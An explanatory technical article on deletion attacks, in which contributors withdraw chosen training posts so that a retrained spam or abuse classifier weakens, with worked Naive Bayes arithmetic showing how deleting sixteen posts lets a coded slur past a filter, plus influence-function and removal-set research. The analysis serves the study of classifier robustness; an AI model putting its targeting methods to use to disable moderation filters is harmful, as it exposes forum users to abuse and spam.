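# Degrading a text classifier by deleting the posts it was trained on

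## How user posts enter and leave a classifier's training data

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and not spam, or abusive and harmless. Email services, forums and chat platforms use classifiers to screen more messages than their staff could read. Most classifiers are built from a large number of posts that people have labeled by class, which a learning algorithm uses to find a rule that reproduces the labels. Spammers change their wording and users change their slang, so operators periodically label newer posts and retrain the classifier.

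Many of the training examples come from ordinary users, who can withdraw their posts. "Withdrawal" covers any act by which a contributor gets a post out of future training, from pressing a delete button to sending a legal request. In a deletion attack, a person or group chooses which posts to withdraw so that the model retrained without them performs worse. This may work without the attackers writing any new posts. The damage can be general, or it can fall on one subgroup, meaning a part of the data that shares a topic, dialect, term or author group.

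Whether deleting posts can degrade a classifier depends first on how posts enter its training data and whether deleting a post also removes it from that data.

### The path of one comment

In an invented example, a reader of a hobby forum reports the comment "Double your coins today, message me for the link." A moderator checks it against the forum's written rules and labels it as spam. The comment and its label then join the training set, the labelled texts from which the model learns. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as the traditional way to build a moderation system. People label posts according to written guidelines, and the operator trains a model on those posts and keeps refining it with feedback and new data. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old posts is often impractical, so labels made under old rules can stay in the set for a long time.

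Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as well as they can across the whole set. The coin comment is one of perhaps 50,000 examples, and it makes "double", "coins" and "link" count slightly more towards spam.

The finished model gives each new text a score, usually a probability. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, the score is the probability that a comment is toxic. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.8, and the forum hides whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more spam but also hides more innocent posts. The decision boundary separates the texts the classifier puts in one class from those it puts in the other, so here it consists of all possible texts that would score exactly 0.8. A genuine collector who writes "message me for a link to my double-struck coins" might score 0.74. The forum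 lets that post through, but a small change in the weights could raise its score above 0.8.

Three weeks later, the spammer deletes the original comment from the forum. This doesn't change the filter, because the operator is still using weights that were trained on the comment. The deletion can matter only when the operator next retrains the model from scratch, and even then it depends on where the operator gets the posts. A training set taken from the live forum will no longer include the comment, but one taken from a copy the operator saved last month still will, even though visitors can't see it.

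An operator who doesn't want to retrain from scratch can use machine unlearning, which updates a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. Unlearning is exact if the result matches retraining, and approximate if it only comes close. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) formally define the ideal behind unlearning in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. They compare a world in which a user hands over some data and later asks for its deletion with one in which the user never hands over anything. Deletion has succeeded if the data collector's memory, and everything the collector has sent to outsiders, look the same or nearly the same in both. A trained model is part of that memory, so the standard covers its weights as well as the stored text. As Garg and colleagues read it, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation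 (GDPR) requires less, because an operator must delete the data but not what processing has derived from it.

Some moderation systems are never fully retrained. *DriftGuard* detects shifts in incoming comments and then updates the model on selected examples rather than the full corpus. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou also uses small updates for KuaiMod, the model described in *VLM as Policy* (2025), which moderates videos rather than text. KuaiMod was trained on 24,562 labelled samples in offline tests, but the deployed version is updated daily on only some hundreds of samples. When each update starts from the previous version's weights, deleting an old post does little, because its effect carries over from version to version.

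Other designs drop the training set. *Policy-as-Prompt* examines systems in which the operator writes the rules directly into the instructions for a large language model, without labelled examples, so users have nothing to withdraw. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that uses labelled cases but involves no retraining. It looks up similar past cases in a library, and each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote on the new post. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases over five rounds, and they accept a batch only when agreement exceeds 95%. If a deletion did reach the library, it would remove a vote immediately.

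The deletion attack is mainly a problem for the older, still common design in which an operator periodically rebuilds the model from stored user posts.

### Ways out of the training data

The delete button is the obvious way to remove posts from the training data. It is probably also the best way for an attacker, because a deletion attack depends on choosing which posts to remove. The button works on one post at a time, while most other channels allow less choice.

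Closing an account can remove less content than deleting individual posts. When a user deletes their account on the chat platform Discord, Discord keeps their messages visible but unlinks them from the account. Discord advises users to delete any content they want removed before closing the account.

People in the European Union also have a legal right, under Article 17 of the GDPR, to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. One ground is that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies; another is that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. An operator can refuse if an exception applies. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the request.

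An objection under Article 21 stops a use of the data without necessarily erasing it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began training its AI on European adults' public posts in May 2025 and offers forms for objecting. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), users don't have to give a reason, and an objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. It covers the whole account but not posts about the objector on other people's accounts. The forms were still in use in October 2026, when Meta's new terms for business accounts caused an outcry. Koebler (2026) reported in *Objection, your honor* that users in Britain and the EU were filing objections and receiving approval emails from Meta.

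Some services let users opt out of training in their settings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets consumers turn off the use of their chats for model improvement. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, this keeps both earlier and new chats out of future training. Users can also keep a single chat out by deleting it.

The last channel is outside companies that hold copies of a platform's posts. Under X's *Developer Policy*, a developer who stores posts from X must delete or modify them when they are deleted or modified on X. The same rule covers posts that an author has made private or that X has suspended or withheld. The developer must act as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request from X or the account owner. X sends large customers deletion and edit notices in near real time. But X also forbids developers to train machine-learning models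 on its data, with an exception for its own model Grok, so on paper these deletions should affect few outside classifiers.

Reddit is the more telling case because it sells posts to AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reported that licensees may not use posts or comments that have since been deleted. The reseller Socialgist's *Reddit Compliance Integration Guide* requires customers to update every copy of the data, including copies outside production systems, within 24 hours of a change notice. A customer who complies and later retrains will do so without the deleted posts, but the deletions have no effect on a model that is never retrained. In a blog post on the policy, *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, Pixel Envy doubted that anyone would retrain a model every time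 a Reddit user deleted something.

### Which deletions reach the model

A deletion's effect on the training data often depends on when it happens. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that authors on three large Reddit advice forums delete roughly half of their submissions, most of them within the first day and week. If an operator collects training data once a month, many of these posts will be written and deleted between collections, so deleting them removes nothing from the training set.

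Deleting a post after training is too late to affect the current model. The Hamburg data protection authority states that training data becomes an irrevocable part of an AI model and that current technology cannot remove its influence. Malta's regulator takes the same view in IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, and adds that this may conflict with the right to erasure. Both authorities were writing about Meta's large generative models. A spam filter can be small enough to retrain overnight, which removes a deleted post's influence if the post is missing from the new training set. Anthropic likewise excludes deleted chats from Claude's future training, but they remain in any model that has already finished training or is partway through it.

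Between those two points, the effect of deleting a post depends on whether the operator keeps its own copy and trains on it. Some operators reserve the right to do this, particularly for safety classifiers.

Discord is the most explicit about keeping deleted posts for training. Deleted content normally leaves its systems, but Discord may keep public posts for between 180 days and two years, for example to train models that detect violations of its rules. According to Discord's *Privacy Policy* (2025), such detection systems draw on content that users have reported, content that breaks the terms of service, and widely available content such as public posts. A spammer who deletes public posts on Discord may therefore leave the spam detector's training data unchanged for up to two years. After that, the deletion could degrade the detector if it still depends on those posts.

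Deleting a chat with Google's assistant Gemini does not delete any copy that human reviewers have already looked at. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The notice also gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of why Google processes Gemini users' data. It doesn't state that Google trains the classifiers on reviewed chats that users have deleted, but it doesn't rule this out.

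OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) promises to remove a deleted chat within 30 days, unless the user has allowed training and OpenAI has already stripped the chat of identifying details and separated it from the account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* has the same exception. OpenAI may also keep content that it has banned for breaking its usage policies, to protect its services from fraud and abuse. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated safety systems have flagged it, and keeps the chat's safety scores for up to seven. Meta's terms, in a copy published by the website ConductAtlas, allow deletion to take longer than the usual 90 days if prompt deletion would interfere with investigating violations or protecting users.

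A company can keep a post without training on it, and most of these policies cover only keeping. When the New York Times and other plaintiffs in a lawsuit demanded that OpenAI retain users' chats, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the retained data and that nobody could use it except to meet legal obligations. Chats kept under those restrictions are left out of the next training run, just as erased chats are.

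Still, the exceptions are widest for content that a service has flagged, banned or reviewed, and an abuse classifier gets its examples of abuse from flagged content. A spammer who deletes spam to make the filter worse at recognizing it is trying to withdraw the posts that the operator has the most reason, and the most explicit permission, to keep. Harmless posts are less protected from deletion. The coin collectors' ordinary chatter trains the filter not to treat "coins" in itself as a sign of spam, and on many services deleting that chatter would remove it from the training data. Discord is an exception because it may keep public posts of any kind.

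The practices described so far are as operators report them. In *Leave No Data Behind*, Rupp, Syrmoudis and Grossklags (2022) tested how online services respond to erasure requests. They asked 90 services to erase the researchers' own data, checked whether public data such as posts remained visible, and more than six months later used their legal right of access to ask what the services still held. A majority showed no observable breach, but 27% failed to comply. Results also differed between requests made with a dedicated button and formal requests under Article 17, so whether data is erased can depend on how the request is made.

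*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) sorts by cause the 205 enforcement decisions that cited Article 17 in the GDPR's first five years. In 54 cases the organisation never replied to the request. In 17 it told the person that it had erased the data when it had done nothing. Another 15 cases involved systems that handled deletion badly, including one at an AI company that could not find all the items in its training set that matched the request. The facial recognition company Clearview AI had a similar problem. It had trained on billions of untagged images from the internet and couldn't pick out all the photos of a given person, and several regulators fined it in 2022.

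Neither study measures how often a deleted post turns up in a later training set. Rupp and colleagues could see only what remained visible or what a service admitted to holding. Sun and colleagues counted failures that came to a regulator's attention, and they point out that a missing reply is much easier to catch than a fault deep in a storage system. The true rate of failed deletions inside training pipelines could well be higher than these cases suggest. Failed deletions harm users' privacy, but they also hinder a deletion attack, since an attacker may receive confirmation that posts were erased while the operator goes on using them.

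### What counts as a deletion attack

Let *D* be the training set and *A* the whole training procedure, so that *A*(*D*) is the classifier the operator gets from *D*. The attacker can withdraw posts from some part of *D*, up to a deletion budget of *k* posts. They choose a set *R* of these posts to withdraw, aiming to maximize the errors that the retrained classifier *A*(*D* − *R*) makes on some set of texts *T*. If *T* is a fair sample of everything on the forum, the attack targets the filter's general performance. If *T* contains only posts by coin collectors, the attack targets a subgroup, and the filter's overall accuracy may hardly change.

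An attack differs from random withdrawal in how the attacker chooses *R*, the set of posts to withdraw. Losing any data can reduce a classifier's accuracy, so a fair test compares the attack with withdrawing the same number of posts at random.

The closest match in the research literature is "adversarial unlearning". *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) uses the term for an unlearning request that a malicious party designs to degrade the model as much as possible. The paper's experiments significantly degraded classifiers even without advanced attack methods, but they do not document an attack on a working platform.

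Two better-known attacks also aim to make a classifier err, and they are easily confused with deletion. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data. The spammer might post hundreds of scam messages and get accomplices to vouch for them as harmless, so that the filter learns from false examples. An attacker can also poison the data by altering only the labels. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), a study of moderation on the social network Mastodon, tested its own classifiers by flipping the labels of 4 posts in every 16 and retraining. A poisoner with access to the labels would make the same kind of change. In a deletion attack, by contrast, every remaining post is genuine and keeps its original label, so an operator who inspects incoming posts for tampering will find none.

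In an evasion attack, the attacker rewords a particular text until the classifier *A*(*D*) no longer flags it, for example by writing "D0uble your c0ins". The training data and the classifier stay the same. Unlike evasion, a deletion attack has no effect until the operator retrains the classifier.

An attacker can also use deletion to attack privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents attacks in which someone who controls some of the records in a dataset deletes them to learn about other people's records. These attacks may leave the model working as well as before.

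For a deletion attack to succeed, the attacker must get the posts removed, and the routes above differ considerably in how precisely they let someone choose which posts to delete. The operator must then retrain the classifier without those posts or make it unlearn them. The attack fails if the operator trains on a saved snapshot that still contains the posts, retains them under a safety exception like Discord's (for as long as the exception lasts), or only makes small updates to the model's old weights.

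Finally, deleting posts degrades a classifier only if the classifier depends on them. If four hundred other spammers have posted the same line about doubling coins, the filter will learn the phrase without the deleted comment. A classifier is more likely to depend on particular posts when data is scarce. Each Mastodon server has its own administrator, and the Fediverse study trained a separate small classifier for each server, using only that server's labelled posts. In a training set that small, a few members might have written most of the examples on a topic, and no other posts would replace theirs if they left.

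## What removing a post does to the decision boundary

Naive Bayes is simple enough that you can work out with a calculator how far a few deletions move its decision boundary. It counts how many comments in each class contain a given word and treats each word as separate evidence.

### A coded insult in twenty comments

Suppose a forum has labelled 1,000 comments as abusive and 1,000 as acceptable. Some members use a harmless-looking word that regulars understand as a slur. The word appears in 20 of the abusive comments and 1 of the acceptable ones.

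Naive Bayes in Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model* estimates how likely an abusive comment is to contain the insult from the fraction of abusive comments that do. It uses add-one smoothing, which adds one to the number of comments containing the word and two to the total number of comments, so that a word missing from one class doesn't get a probability of zero there. The estimates are 21/1,002 for abusive comments and 2/1,002 for acceptable ones, a ratio of 10.5. The insult's weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(10.5) = 2.35.

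To score a new comment, the classifier adds up the weights of its words, plus a small amount for each vocabulary word it lacks and a term for the relative size of the two classes. That last term is zero here because the classes are the same size. If the total is above zero, the comment is more likely abusive than not, and the forum hides it. If a new comment contains the insult but is otherwise friendly, so that the rest of its score is −1.0, its total is +1.35, which corresponds to a 79% probability of abuse.

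Then the members who wrote 18 of the 20 abusive comments delete them, and the forum retrains. The insult now occurs in 2 of 982 abusive comments, and its weight is the logarithm of 3/984 divided by 2/1,002, or 0.42. The abusive class has also become slightly smaller, which takes off another 0.02. If the rest of the comment still adds −1.0, the total is −0.59 and the forum lets the comment through. (The other words in the deleted posts would lose a little weight too, which the example ignores.)

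| Abusive comments with the insult that leave | Weight of the insult | Score of the new comment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35 | +1.35 |
| 1 | 2.30 | +1.30 |
| 10 | 1.71 | +0.70 |
| 16 | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| 18 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| 20 | −0.67 | −1.69 |

The comment still scores well above zero after half of the posts are deleted. It first gets through after the sixteenth deletion. If all 20 are deleted, the insult counts as a sign of good behaviour, because the only remaining comment that contains it is acceptable.

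Deleting 18 of the forum's 2,000 comments at random would barely change the insult's weight. In about five draws out of six, none of the 20 would be deleted and the weight would stay near 2.35. Losing one of the 20 would lower it only to 2.30.

The targeted deletions move the boundary a long way for comments containing the insult but barely affect other comments. The smaller abusive class lowers the other comments' scores by 0.018. The absence of the insult used to count very slightly in a comment's favour and now counts for almost nothing, which brings those scores back up by the same amount. Only 21 of the 2,000 comments contained the insult, so if future comments resemble the old ones, overall accuracy can fall by at most about one percentage point.

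### How logistic regression responds to a missing post

Logistic regression also gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, but it fits all the weights together instead of counting one word at a time. Each training post has a loss, which is large when the model gives the post's true label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to minimise the average loss over all *n* posts. The regularised version adds a penalty for large weights, to keep the model from relying too heavily on a word that appears only a few times in the training posts.

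Retraining a classifier without a post shows exactly what removing that post does, but repeating this for every post in a large training set takes too long. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a method from robust statistics to estimate the effect from the trained model, without retraining.

The shortcut starts from the fact that the average slope of the loss, including the penalty, is zero at the best weights. Each post contributes its own slope, or gradient, ∇*L*, the direction in which that post's loss rises fastest. Some posts pull a weight up and others pull it down, and these pulls balance at the best weights.

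When post *i* leaves, its pull disappears, and the average slope at the old weights becomes −(1/*n*) ∇*L*ᵢ instead of zero. The weights therefore have to move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, a matrix called the Hessian and written *H*, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. A small shift Δθ changes the slope by about *H*Δθ. Setting this equal to the missing pull, (1/*n*) ∇*L*ᵢ, and solving gives

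Δθ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ᵢ

The influence of a post is this estimated change in the model, or the resulting change in a prediction. For logistic regression, multiplying Δθ by another text's word counts gives the estimated change in that text's score.

The factor 1/*n* is the post's share of the training set. A single post has little weight in a set of 50,000 posts and a hundred times as much in a set of 500.

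The gradient measures how strongly the post pulls on each weight. The post pulls only on the weights for its own words, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, the strength is 0.01, and at 30% it is 0.7. Koh and Liang note that posts with a high loss therefore have more influence, and that outliers can dominate the model. So deleting posts that are difficult for the model, such as abuse in friendly language, tends to do more damage than deleting the most obvious abuse.

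The last factor, *H*⁻¹, is the inverse of the curvature. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training posts. Moving a word's weight makes the model worse on the other posts that contain the word, so the weight moves less when there are many of them. Suppose one word occurs in 1,000 posts and another in 20, and the model is about equally sure of all of them. Ignoring the penalty and any overlap between words, removing one post moves the rarer word's weight about fifty times as far. The penalty reduces this difference because it adds the same curvature for every word, however rare.

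Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a logistic regression model that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained the model once without each image. The estimates closely matched the actual effects.

The standard estimate can be less accurate for text models, since a model with one weight per word may have nearly as many weights as training posts. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested logistic regression on several datasets, including the Enron spam collection, with 4,137 training emails and 3,294 word features. The standard estimate was typically smaller than the true effect, partly because *H* still includes the curvature that the removed post supplied. They correct for this by dividing each post's influence by 1 − *h*, where *h*, the post's leverage, measures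 how much of the curvature in the post's own direction comes from that post. The correction matters less as the training set grows or the penalty gets stronger.

### Why the effects don't add up

Adding up the separate influences of deleted posts can underestimate the damage. In the coded-insult example, deleting 18 posts lowers the insult's weight by 1.93. The first deletion lowers it by 0.048, and multiplying that by 18 gives 0.86, less than half the true drop.

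The reason is that after one of the 20 posts containing the insult is deleted, the model can still learn nearly the same thing from the other 19. When only three are left, deleting one lowers the weight by 0.29, six times the 0.048 from the first deletion. Correcting each influence for leverage wouldn't close the gap, because 0.048 is already the exact effect of a single deletion. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof that their method is accurate assumes that different training examples overlap little, which isn't true of 20 posts built around the same insult.

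Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how common this kind of underestimate is. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, again including the Enron emails, and built 1,700 groups of training examples for each. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most contained similar examples, such as ones that shared a feature. For each group, they compared the summed influence of its examples with the actual effect of retraining without the group. The sums were usually too small, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. An attacker who can't retrain the model could therefore still tell which of several groups of posts matters most, but would probably underestimate its effect.

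Koh and colleagues derive a formula for the gap when the removed posts are identical copies. Removing *m* copies has an effect approximately equal to the sum of their influences divided by 1 − *mh*, where *h* is again the leverage of one copy. When the copies supply most of the curvature in their own direction, *mh* is close to 1 and the effect is much larger than the sum, though the penalty keeps it finite.

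In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove an exact result for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. Removing all *c* copies of a training example has *c*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *ch*) times the effect of removing one, where *h* is the leverage of each copy. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.05 each, the ratio is 19 rather than 10, an effect they call amplification.

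Deleting one post can also undo part of the effect of deleting others, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Suppose the forum's members delete all 21 comments that contain the insult, including the acceptable one, to be thorough. The insult's weight then falls to 0.02, because the classifier has no evidence about it either way. Deleting only the 20 abusive comments would have done more damage, lowering the weight to −0.67.

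Both effects make it hard to find the worst possible set of posts to delete. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show why with an exact formula for a single regression coefficient. When a set of examples leaves, the coefficient changes by

(pull of the removed examples) / (curvature of the remaining examples)

Each deletion can change both parts. An example with a modest pull may look unimportant on its own, but if it supplies a lot of curvature, removing it magnifies the effect of every other deletion. In a five-point illustration by Konrad and Kuschnig, the point with the largest individual effect isn't in the most influential set of three. Someone who deletes the strongest point first, then the next strongest, never finds that set.

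This is consistent with the high rank correlations that Koh and colleagues found, because they compared groups they had built in advance, while an attacker searches for an extreme case, where the interactions between posts matter most. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the summed influence had the wrong sign. Adding up influences is a reasonable way to find a damaging set of posts, but it may miss the most damaging one.

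Influence estimates are less reliable for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the formula assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which deep networks generally don't have. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) found a significant rank correlation between estimated and true effects only for a small network trained on handwritten digits, and the estimates became much less accurate as the number of parameters grew. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed all the sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, from a small language model's training data, then retrained it to confirm that it had learned the property from them. They then tested whether influence estimates on the full model pointed to those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average,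 but they didn't always have the property. Someone attacking a neural classifier would have a poorer guide to which posts to delete, though the damage wouldn't necessarily be smaller if they happened to delete the right ones.

### One comment, one topic or the whole filter

The smallest kind of damage is a single changed decision. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied this with regularised logistic regression on text. In one example, the model wrongly classified as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing one negative training review, which complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", and retraining would have reversed the decision. The two reviews have little in common beyond a few words, such as "sex" and "drugs", but that overlap was enough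 for the training review to change how the model classified the other.

In this case the removal corrected a mistake, but the same mechanism can turn a correct decision into a wrong one, as it did for the comment with the coded insult. One changed decision may be weak evidence about the rest of the model, because the film review was presumably close to the boundary and most others would have stayed on the same side.

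Damage to a subgroup is more useful to an attacker because it also affects texts that nobody has written yet. After the 18 deletions, the forum's filter is weaker against every future comment that uses the coded insult. It will still catch some of those comments because they contain other abusive words, but the friendlier ones will get through.

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, analyse an extreme case. They divide all possible examples into subgroups, each with one correct label, and the label of one subgroup gives no information about the label of any other. The best possible classifier then memorises the label of each subgroup it has seen and guesses on the rest. Deleting some of a subgroup's examples has no effect, since one remaining example is enough to learn the label. If the last example is deleted, the classifier guesses and gets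 half of that subgroup wrong. Overall error rises by half the subgroup's frequency, so losing a subgroup that makes up 2% of all texts adds one percentage point.

Real text is messier than this, since a word can appear in both classes, and the classifier missed the coded-insult comment even while four of the abusive examples were still in the training set. But Cianfarani and Cohen's model explains why accuracy on a rare subgroup can collapse while overall accuracy barely changes. The subgroup has too few posts to add much to the total error, however badly the classifier does on it.

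Lowering overall accuracy takes far more deletions. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ranked the 6,920 training sentences by memorisation, meaning how much the model's prediction on each sentence depended on having trained on it. Removing the top 30%, about 2,100 sentences, lowered test accuracy by only 1.44 percentage points, about twice the 0.70 points lost by removing a random 30%. Zheng and Jiang weren't looking for the most harmful set to remove, so an attacker who searched for it might lower accuracy further.

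The number of examples a contributor wrote is also a poor guide to how much removing them will damage the model overall. Koh and colleagues studied a large dataset of sentences that crowdworkers wrote for a language-understanding task. Removing all 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker made the model worse, but across workers, the number of examples didn't predict the effect on test performance.

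Overall accuracy can also hide a serious failure when one class is small. Only 11% of the posts in the hate speech data that Yang and colleagues used are hateful, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 89% of the time. Their word-count model was right 87% of the time. If it stopped flagging posts altogether, an operator who watched only accuracy might think it had improved.

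### Which parts of a classifier are most exposed

Rare terms are the clearest weak point. Few posts determine their weights, so each deletion changes those weights more. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to an accurate classifier is often too little data on rare and unusual examples, rather than noise in the labels. It notes that text-labelling datasets commonly contain a few very frequent kinds of example and a great many infrequent ones.

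For these cases, the classifier may depend on a single training example. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, on which accuracy depended strongly on particular training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended strongly on only one. Image results may not carry over to text in detail, but Zheng and Jiang found that the text examples a model memorises most are also unusual. The most memorised negative reviews contained more positive phrases than negative reviews generally do, often because the reviewer praised something before dismissing the film.

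Texts near the decision boundary are also vulnerable, like the coin collector's comment that scored just under the forum's threshold. If the coded-insult comment had started at +0.2 instead of +1.35, far fewer deletions would have flipped it. Yang and colleagues found that predictions closer to the boundary generally took fewer removals to flip, but that some confident predictions also depended on a small set of training examples. The classifier's confidence therefore can't replace measuring how many removals a prediction takes to flip.

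Small classes are at risk because deleting the same number of posts removes a larger share of them. The hate speech training set has 9,632 posts, of which roughly 1,060 are hateful. Deleting 100 hateful posts removes over 9% of the hateful class, while deleting 100 other posts removes about 1% of the non-hateful class.

Deleting posts from one class also changes the balance between the classes, which can move the whole boundary. Koh and colleagues saw this in a dataset of texts about chemicals and diseases labelled by automatic rules, each of which gave only one kind of label. When they removed everything that a widely applicable rule had labelled, the model did better on one class and worse on the other. On a forum, losing many abusive posts would make the filter more lenient, while losing many acceptable posts would make it stricter, so that it hid more harmless comments.

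### When other posts or earlier training fill the gap

Deleting a post can have little effect when other copies remain in the training data, as with the coin spam that hundreds of people had posted. If 200 abusive comments had contained the coded insult instead of 20, its weight would have started at 4.61, and deleting 18 of them would have lowered it only to 4.53. The comment would still have scored above +3.5.

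This protection depends on who controls the copies. If 200 different people wrote the 200 comments, a small group can't remove most of them, but one person who posted the same line from 200 accounts can remove them all, and amplification makes the last deletions have the largest effect. An operator therefore needs to know how many independent authors mention a term, as well as how many posts do.

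Related posts can substitute for a deleted post without being copies of it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers removed every instance of an unusual construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from a language model's training data. The model still learned to accept the construction because related phrases remained. But in another experiment they describe, which used invented words, models learned from direct examples and failed to learn from indirect ones. These experiments tested grammar, not abuse detection. They suggest that a classifier can sometimes work out the meaning of a coded insult from related posts, but they don't show how often it would.

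A pretrained language model can also make up for deleted posts, because it has already learned from a large body of text, most of which the forum's members didn't write and can't withdraw. If the forum deletes its only examples of a well-known slur, the model may still place the slur close to other insults. A classifier that only counts words treats two insults with the same meaning as unrelated unless the training posts connect them.

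Yang and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They trained the same kind of logistic regression on word counts and on features from BERT, a pretrained language model, and then tried to flip individual predictions by removing training examples. This worked less often with the BERT features in all five text tasks. The share of flipped predictions fell from 91% to 68% for tweet sentiment, from 60% to 44% for hate speech, and from 78% to 72% for film reviews.

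That is modest evidence that pretraining helps. The search relied on influence estimates and could miss sets that would have worked. With the BERT features, it also returned more sets that failed to flip the prediction when Yang and colleagues retrained. Where it did find a set, the BERT version didn't consistently need more removals. BERT also stayed fixed, so deletions could affect only the simple classifier on top of it.

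Pretraining probably helps least with a new coded insult. If the word took on its hostile meaning after the language model's training data was collected, or only within one forum, pretraining covers only the innocent meaning. The filter can then learn the hostile meaning only from the forum's own labelled posts, and the people who use the insult may have written most of them.

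## How few posts must go to change a decision

In the coded-insult example, deleting sixteen of the filter's 2,000 training comments let a comment through. Those sixteen are a removal set for that comment, meaning that deleting them and retraining the filter changes how it classifies the comment. In symbols, *R* is a removal set for a text *x* if *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D* − *R*) put *x* in different classes. The size of the smallest removal set, *k*, measures how fragile the decision is.

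With two classes, there is nearly always some set of posts whose removal would change the decision. A filter retrained without any abusive posts would have only acceptable comments to learn from, so it would accept everything. For a flagged comment, *k* therefore can't be larger than the number of abusive posts in the training set. An attacker cares how far below that limit *k* is.

### Too many sets to try

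The obvious way to find the smallest set of posts whose removal changes a decision is to retrain without each post in turn, then without each pair, each set of three, and so on. A training set of 6,920 film reviews contains about 24 million pairs and 55 billion sets of three. At one second per retraining, the pairs would take nine months and the sets of three about 1,750 years. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an economic study with 16,500 participants. Trying the removal of every set of 16 participants at the same speed would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

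Researchers estimate each post's influence on the decision, remove the posts that seem to matter most, and retrain the classifier once. If the decision changes, removing those posts is enough to change it, however rough the estimates were. But the search may have missed a smaller set, so the number removed is only an upper limit on *k*, the smallest number of posts whose removal changes the decision. If the decision doesn't change, removing a different set of the same size might still change it.

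### Removal sets in five text tasks

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on text. They searched for removal sets in five tasks: recognising positive film reviews, positive tweets, "A"-grade student essays, texts expressing joy rather than sadness, and hateful forum posts. For each task, they trained one regularised logistic regression on word counts and another on BERT features.

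The simpler algorithm estimates how much removing each training text would change the predicted probability for one test text. It adds training texts to the removal set in order of estimated effect, largest first, until the summed estimates would move the prediction across the threshold. If it runs out of training texts first, it returns no set.

The iterative algorithm starts from that set and tries to shrink it. It adjusts the model's weights to approximate the effect of removing the set, re-estimates the influence of the texts in it, and looks for a smaller group among them that would be enough to change the decision. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, after 2.3 passes on average. For hate speech classification using word counts, this reduced the average size of the set from 808 posts to 415.

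The table gives the iterative algorithm's results, with the average set size also converted into a share of the training data.

| Task | Training texts | Features | Set found | Flip confirmed by retraining | Average set size | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | Word counts | 78% | 78% | 151 | 2.2% |
| | | BERT | 79% | 72% | 303 | 4.4% |
| Essays | 11,678 | Word counts | 12% | 11% | 134 | 1.1% |
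| | | BERT | 9% | 8% | 135 | 1.2% |
| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | Word counts | 91% | 91% | 345 | 3.8% |
| | | BERT | 83% | 71% | 327 | 3.6% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | Word counts | 67% | 60% | 415 | 4.3% |
| | | BERT | 53% | 44% | 239 | 2.5% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | Word counts | 99% | 91% | 177 | 1.0% |
| | | BERT | 90% | 68% | 569 | 3.2% |

For hate speech classification using word counts, the algorithm found a set of training posts to delete for 67% of the test posts. Retraining without those sets changed the decision for 60% of all test posts, so about nine in ten of the sets worked.

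The average sizes cover only the texts for which the algorithm found a set, so they can make a robust task look fragile. The essay grader was the hardest of the five to attack, and the algorithm found no set for about nine essays in ten. Yet the essays have the smallest average sets, at 134 and 135.

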